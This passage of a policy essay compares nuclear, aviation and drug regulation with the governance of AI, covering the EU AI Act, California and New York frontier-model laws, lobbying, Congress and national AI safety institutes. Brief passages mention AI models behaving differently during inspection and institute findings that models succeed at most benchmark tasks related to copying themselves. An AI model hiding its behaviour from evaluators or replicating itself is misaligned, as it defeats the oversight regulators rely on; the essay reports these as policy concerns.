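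The House passed a bill to change the law itself the same month. The bill would end the mandatory review of every reactor application (Office of Congresswoman Diana Harshbarger, *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Democrats warned in July that it could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*, 2026). But by September the bill and five others had cleared committee unanimously (Finan, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, 2026).

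The bill is easier to defend than the order. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, the panel itself could decline to review issues that didn't merit its attention, and would focus on novel ones it hadn't already examined. A second review of an identical design by the same experts would add little. But a panel with few staff, advising a commission under pressure to meet deadlines, might treat too few issues as novel.

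Nobody yet knows whether any of this has made reactors less safe. The United States has had only one partial meltdown at a commercial plant since the NRC opened, so a few more years without an accident would be weak evidence that reactors are as safe as before.

### Aviation: the company's employees as inspectors

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

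The MAX had new software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing made it more powerful during development without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to know understood the change. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that at least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, but none told the agency.

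On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, European regulators on March 12, and the FAA on March 13.

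Foreign regulators acted first, and Congress made the lasting correction. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, introduced penalties for pressuring them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

Congress was also part of the problem. A law enacted on October 5, 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash, pushed the FAA to delegate more. The law didn't cause the crashes, because the FAA had approved the MAX in 2017, but it shows that legislators had paid much more attention to the industry's complaints about delay than to any warning about safety.

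Congress then relaxed part of its 2020 reform law, which barred the FAA from approving new airliners after 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew. Two unfinished versions of Boeing's MAX were going to miss the deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements. Boeing reasonably argued that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer if the cockpits match. But the exemption is also an example of the flood-plain problem that Kydland and Prescott described, with the legislature giving way rather than the regulator.

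The FAA's overall record is still very good. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. The National Transportation Safety Board deserves part of the credit. It is a separate body that investigates accidents but can't regulate, so it has no rules of its own to defend. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the board blamed Boeing and also found that the FAA's oversight had been ineffective.

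More insulation from politicians would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the FAA's weakness was that the people who understood the software best worked for Boeing. An AI safety body that relies on developers to test their own models has a similar weakness.

### Medicines: two kinds of error

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is useless or harmful, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. The FDA's most famous decision avoided the first error. Its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused, from 1960, to clear thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

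In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the new law. New drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the law, and weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He concluded that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

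The decline had other causes too, since the flow of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain. The productivity of drug research fell sharply in both countries, but roughly twice as steeply in the United States, and they attributed a significant part of the difference to regulation. Peltzman was therefore probably right that regulation reduced the flow of new drugs, but too confident about the size of the effect.

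If both errors matter, the right amount of caution depends on how bad each one is. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work. A trial gives each drug a score that averages 0 if the drug is useless and 2.8 if it works, with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a cutoff c. If approving a useless drug is K times as bad as rejecting a good one, the regulator should minimise

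K × (share of useless drugs approved) + (share of good drugs rejected)

The best cutoff is c = 1.4 + ln(K)/2.8, which gives these results:

| Approving a useless drug, compared with rejecting a good one | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as bad | 2.4% | 20% |
| Equally bad | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| One fifth as bad | 20% | 2.4% |

The conventional standard in drug trials lets through about 2.5% of useless drugs. In this example, a regulator that uses it acts as if wrongful approval were about five times as bad as wrongful rejection. That may be reasonable for a headache pill but not for a drug for people who will otherwise die within months.

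Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) did this calculation for real diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They estimated the harm of each error from data on the death and disability each disease causes, and chose the size of the trial along with the threshold. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. A single fixed threshold can therefore be too conservative for some diseases and too aggressive for others.

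These figures depend on how bad the researchers assumed each kind of error to be. They leave out some hard-to-measure effects, such as a loss of public trust if a quarter of useless cancer drugs reached patients. Still, the method separates the value judgement from the statistics. A legislature could say how much worse one error is than the other, and specialists could work out the threshold. The AI equivalent would be much harder to calculate, but legislators could at least state their ratio.

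Congress has corrected the FDA both for reviewing drugs too slowly and for monitoring their safety too weakly. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, it let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. In 2004 the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and colleagues estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order new studies and warnings for drugs already on sale.

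Industry fees provided 65% of the funding for the FDA's work, according to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute. Every five years, the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use the money, and it reports back on whether it met its deadlines. AI Now argues that this arrangement weakens the FDA by making it answerable to the companies it reviews.

Deadlines may also affect the quality of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding holds, the NRC's new 18-month limit carries a similar risk, though a deadline could also end delays that don't improve safety.

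Politicians have rarely overruled the FDA on a drug. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, publicly blocked the agency's plan to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge found that her decision had been political and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. The FDA had little formal insulation from politicians, but its scientific reputation and the public record made interference visible, and a court could then reverse it.

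### Does independence on paper mean independence in practice?

The FDA has more independence than its statute suggests, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may have had less than its statute suggests since 2025. Researchers have also looked for differences between regulators' legal and actual independence in Europe.

*De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Martino Maggetti, 2007) compared sixteen regulatory agencies in western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age mattered, as did the number of politicians who could block a policy change and how closely the agency worked with its counterparts in other countries. With sixteen agencies, one or two unusual cases can greatly affect the result.

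Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* They judged independence in practice partly from the careers of agency heads, including how often those heads left office early. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure. The two studies can be reconciled, because legal protection can make independence more likely on average even if some well-protected agencies give in and some poorly protected ones resist.

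If politicians can't dismiss or instruct a regulator, they may take more care to appoint an ally. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) examined more than 700 senior appointments in sixteen countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed to agencies with more legal independence. A law that protects an AI commissioner from dismissal would therefore need to restrict appointments too.

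Fewer studies test whether independent regulators make better decisions. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) did so for competition authorities, which police mergers and cartels. Authorities with more formal independence received better ratings from specialists who deal with them. Duties to account to politicians had no significant effect on the ratings, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a body that is both independent and accountable. But many of those specialists are lawyers and economists who work for companies, and they may value predictable decisions more than the public does.

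None of these studies measured deaths or accidents. They mostly cover economic regulators such as telecoms and competition authorities, so they are better evidence of whether the law can limit politicians' influence over regulators than of whether limiting it improves safety.

### What AI safety lacks

Airlines make millions of flights a year, so aviation regulators can learn from accidents and from the many smaller incidents that come before them. Drug regulators can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who didn't. AI safety has very little evidence of this kind about catastrophic risk. A regulator would need to see about 30,000 comparable releases without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the risk of mass deaths was no more than one in 10,000 per release.

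Meltdowns are also too rare for nuclear regulators to estimate the risk from past accidents, so from the 1970s they combined the failure rates of individual parts. If a pump fails once in every 1,000 uses and its backup once in every 100, both fail together once in 100,000, provided the failures are independent. These estimates were uncertain, partly because one fault can disable both pumps, but engineers could measure how often a pump breaks. They don't have a comparable list of parts for a large AI model. The GAO describes how the NRC also uses inspections and performance indicators to detect decline at operating plants, but nobody has yet established which measurements would give early warning of an AI catastrophe.

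AI models are harder to inspect than pumps or reactors because they may behave differently during an inspection and their designs change every few months. An AI safety body could have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's legal protections and the FDA's power to refuse approval and still make many more mistakes than either agency, because it would know less about what it was approving.

It is also less clear when a regulator would step in for AI. The FDA has power because a company can't market a drug without its approval, and AI Now points out that AI has no equivalent approval step across the industry. A law covering every company that builds an AI system for its own use would treat Walmart as an AI company, while a law covering only models on sale would miss any that did harm inside the developer before release.

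## How have legislatures handled AI safety rules so far?

Congress wrote the safety principles for reactors, aircraft and medicines decades ago, and specialised agencies have applied them since. Legislatures are still writing the principles for AI. Their record can be judged on how quickly they acted, how well their rules fit the technology, how much they yielded to lobbying, and whether they stuck to the rules they passed.

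### Europe's late rewrite

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that this first version followed familiar product safety law and focused on particular uses of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People could use it for almost anything, so a law organised by use had no obvious place for it. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models in the last stages of the negotiations.

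In November 2023, after lobbying by European developers such as the French company Mistral, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the EU AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The final text kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers don't need approval before releasing a model.

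The EU's binding rules for frontier models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. That is slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months, but the EU still had such rules before any American state did.

### Changing a number without a new law

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A company can estimate this figure before training begins. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company has two weeks to notify the authorities after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model has done so, and it can argue that the model is an exception.

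However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. By 2026, developers could match a model that was exactly at the threshold in 2024 using only 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would miss the new model. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies cross the threshold with models that were no longer remarkable. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) makes a similar criticism and adds that developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which gives it much of the same ability for far less computation.

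Legislators foresaw part of this problem. They told the Commission to update the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. According to the text published by Mishcon de Reya, either the elected European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers vote, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows that the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

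The EU's legislature wrote the rule, delegated much of the work of making it measurable, and kept a veto over changes to the threshold. Changing the duties themselves still requires new legislation. This is close to the division Scherer recommends, although the Commission is a general executive with many other interests, and the AI Office is one of its departments.

### Was the Digital Omnibus a retreat?

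The AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. Parliament approved the AI amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

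| Rule | Change |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed 16 months, to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Postponed 12 months, to August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Grace period cut from six months to three, ending December 2, 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New ban from December 2, 2026 |
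| Duties for general-purpose models | Remain in force |

The official reason for the delay was to ensure that the necessary standards were in place, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Legislators had written general requirements in 2024 and relied on European standards bodies to supply the technical details, but those bodies fell behind. Enforcing the rules on time would have left companies to guess what counted as compliance.

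Even so, the delay put companies that had paid to comply by August 2026 at a disadvantage to rivals that had waited, and gave both a reason to doubt the next deadline. Kydland and Prescott described this problem, in which people act on what they expect a government to do later. The Commission had wanted the new start dates to depend partly on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around and make any further postponement obvious.

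The new ban shows a legislature responding quickly. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Spain pressed for a ban. Slovenia supported the idea but warned against duplicating existing law, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban became law about seven months after the scandal. But this was an easy case, because the harm was visible and hardly anyone defended the product.

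The EU had set deadlines for rules whose technical content didn't exist yet, and on balance, postponing them looks like a reasonable response to that mistake. The postponement is weak evidence of how steady the EU would be on catastrophic risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, points out that they didn't roll back any rules already in force, including the duties for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

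### California and New York gave up the release ban

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and would have barred developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would also have needed annual outside audits and a way to shut their models down completely.

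Legislators had already softened the bill before the final vote. They removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it hasn't overridden one in more than four decades.

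Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on similar ideas. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the release ban, the audits and the shutdown requirement.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small models was sound, since the EU's threshold has the same weakness. But SB 53 also starts at 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If small models had been the main worry, SB 53 should have covered more developers than SB 1047. The academics' preference for transparency and the industry's opposition better explain the change.

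New York's RAISE Act lost its release ban too, in the negotiations between legislators and Governor Hochul.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Public safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
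| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| New specialised state body | Board to approve updated thresholds | None | None | Office that can issue regulations |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. If a developer expected to earn far more than $1 million from an early release, the penalty alone would not deter it. The developer would also have to care about its reputation or later lawsuits.

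A serious argument for the weaker laws is that nobody could reliably measure "unreasonable risk", so the release ban might have left a court to decide, after a disaster, what a developer should have known. Published plans and incident reports also give legislators evidence for a stricter rule later. But legislators may never write that rule, and companies may learn to publish plans that commit them to very little.

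New York legislators gave up a safety principle in exchange for a new state office that wasn't in the bill they first passed. The office could make the remaining duties more demanding.

The states were also quicker than the EU. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, less than two years after Wiener introduced its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024. Other legislatures have borrowed from these state laws. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and a draft US House bill uses the same thresholds for revenue and catastrophic harm as New York's act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

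### What has the industry's money bought?

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, reported more than $24 million. Spending on elections has since become much larger, and goes mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

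AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections.

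The biggest fight between the Leading the Future and Public First networks was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the race accounted for 42% of the two networks' primary spending. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

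The spending was little more effective in the November elections. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest amount in a competitive race, to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

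The networks' money may have had influence even where they lost elections. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring the next RAISE Act now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may well make the winner more willing to listen to the donor. The networks have also moved into state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

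It is harder to say whether lobbying shaped the laws themselves. The final California and New York acts moved towards what most large developers had lobbied for. This isn't enough to show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because Newsom's academic advisers had their own reasons for starting with transparency. Public First's spending needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but it might also gain from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't.

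### Congress protected state laws and passed none of its own

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as a short passage in a tax and spending bill of more than a thousand pages. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. A Senate version pressed states to comply by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money. State officials from both parties and children's safety groups objected. A compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years collapsed, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

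The vote is good evidence that Congress can refuse a wealthy industry. It also raises doubts about the technical quality of Congress's work, since one chamber had approved a major change to AI policy that some of its members hadn't noticed. The Senate only had to delete a few paragraphs, which is easier than passing a safety law because that requires agreement on what the law should say.

The main obstacle to a federal AI safety law has been preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Developers have reason to dislike following different rules in each state. Hadfield notes that legislators had introduced over 1,000 state AI bills by mid-2025. Many Republicans therefore want any federal safety law to override state laws. Many Democrats and safety groups fear giving up existing state laws for a federal law that might be weaker. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican,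 and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft with a three-year preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, said it would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling".

The draft met resistance in both parties. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI refused to back it, and that the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, planned to look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Senate negotiators also discussed preemption, combined with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of September those talks had stalled. The Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, told Everett and Gold that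 he was "frustrated" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Party leaders also control which bills reach a vote. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections dealt with electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". This fits the worry that voters reward politicians for dealing with visible costs, such as monthly electricity bills, rather than catastrophic risks that households may never see evidence of.

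As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general safety statute for frontier models. The obstacles that slow a law's passage also make it durable. President Biden's executive order on AI required no vote, and his successor rescinded it in his first week in office. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues from this example that rules in statutes are more likely to survive a change of government, and that Congress should stop assuming the executive branch will always want to enforce them.

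### Who can tell Congress that a developer is wrong?

Asterisk argues that Congress is poorly placed to check what it hears because it relies on lobbyists, the executive branch and a small group of outside experts, some of whom are less independent than they seem.

Congress used to get advice on science and technology from its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which employed up to about 200 people and produced some 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. The office cost about $22 million a year. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding it. Critics also said that its reports took too long, sometimes two years, and some Republicans thought it leaned towards the Democrats.

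The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office just by funding it again. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have proposed reviving and modernising it. Tillis was also the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, so the idea appeals to people who disagree about regulation.

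Better advice would probably improve the quality of AI bills more than their speed. An engineer could have told senators whether a threshold of 10^26 operations made sense, but no technical report can settle whether federal law should override California's. And if the new office took two years over a report, as the old one sometimes did, its findings on AI would describe models no longer in use.

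Some legislators also want a specialised committee. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter released on November 19 that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI with its own resources (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin has called for a committee of both chambers, modelled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

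The atomic energy committee is a mixed precedent. It had expert staff, access to secrets and unusual power over legislation, so it avoided the split that later weakened oversight of the intelligence agencies. But its members became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear power in Washington, and Congress abolished it in 1977, soon after breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission for similar reasons. A specialised committee, like a specialised agency, can grow too close to the industry it oversees.

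### What elected politicians can do that officials can't

Legislators can negotiate AI safety rules together with other policies. SB 53 combined duties for developers with plans for a public computing cluster that would give university researchers access to expensive hardware. The Obernolte and Trahan draft covered jobs as well as model safety, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public a half share in the largest AI companies. A safety commission could block a model, but it couldn't retrain displaced workers, tax the model's profits or decide who should own it. If the public will accept some risk from AI only in return for a share of the benefits, a legislature would have to make that deal.

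Each subject added to a bill gives some legislators another reason to vote no. Preemption was supposed to win Republican and industry support for safety rules, but it has driven Democrats away instead. Bargaining also gave the moratorium its best chance of passing, because members who wanted the tax cuts in the same bill had to accept the moratorium too.

Another advantage of legislatures is open debate. Citizens can read Newsom's objections to SB 1047, compare that bill with SB 53 and hold him responsible for the difference. But legislatures can also work in private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, conducted much of the chamber's work on AI in closed meetings, some with the heads of the largest AI companies. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake. The meetings led to a policy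 roadmap but no comprehensive law.

Elections can also push legislators to act. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that members of both parties had launched new efforts or revived old bills within about a week. Two months later, more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

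These figures don't show that voters want any particular rule. The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity and water use. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Almost everyone could support "guardrails" and still disagree about which models a law should stop.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that they argue AI's rapid growth demands action. Hickenlooper expects them to hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, so at least four Republicans would have to support a safety bill. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". If he vetoed the bill, the Senate would need 67 votes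 to override him, including at least eleven from Republicans.

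## What has happened to the AI safety bodies that already exist?

The US executive branch had already set up a small AI safety body on its own while Congress argued about a safety law for frontier models. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, the same month that Britain announced a similar institute, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical institutions that focused on the safety of advanced models and had no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office, also dating from early 2024, differs because it enforces a statute, the AI Act.

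| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Commerce Department decision | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Who can redirect it | Ministers | The commerce secretary and the president | The Commission, within the limits of the act |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million to set up |
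| Can it demand information from developers? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Change of task | Bias and freedom of speech ruled out in 2025 | Turned towards standards and innovation in 2025 | Began enforcement in 2026 |

The British budget is an estimate based on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

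Executives can create an AI safety body quickly. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and had turned it into an institute by November. The EU took more than five years from proposing the AI Act to gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. However, if a government created a body without a legislative vote, it can usually change that body without one.

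### Britain narrowed its institute and kept the testing

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the British institute, said it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

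Kyle explained the change to the chair of a House of Commons committee in a letter that UK Parliament published as *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle wrote that this matched what the public expected of such a body.

He also denied that much had changed, saying in a written statement on the UK Parliament website that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts worried that the government was pivoting from safety to national security. They included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

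Both sides had a case. Sunak had included bias, but by 2024 the institute's published tests dealt with cyberattacks, dangerous chemistry and biology, models acting on their own, and users getting around safeguards. The institute had no founding statute for the two sides to argue from, so the current minister decided its mandate.

The narrower remit probably did little harm to the body's work on catastrophic risks. It may even have helped, since a body that tests for biological weapons and leaves discrimination to other regulators is harder to accuse of being a "shadow legislator". It is more worrying that Kyle made the change so easily, because a later minister could remove biological weapons from the remit in the same way.

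The institute has continued to test models and publish results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which assesses six arrangements for governing AI, cites the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's researchers found that leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks that normally require a professional with more than ten years' experience. Models also succeeded in more than 60% of attempts at benchmark tasks related to copying themselves, although the researchers thought real-world replication was still unlikely under current conditions. Anyone can use the institute's testing software, Inspect, so it would remain available if a government closed the institute.

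By October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It had also moved closer to the prime minister. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The taskforce reports directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On November 29 the institute wrote to him (AI Security Institute, 2026), and his office published the letter the next day.

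This arrangement should get a warning to the top of government quickly. It could also make public disagreement with the government more awkward, since the institute's vice-chair now advises the government on the same subject.

### The American center has had three names in three years

The US institute began with $10 million and about a dozen staff. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before release. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also asked it to resist foreign regulation that he considered a needless burden on American companies.

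The center's leadership then became unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of the center's parent institute has since been acting director.

On September 29, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

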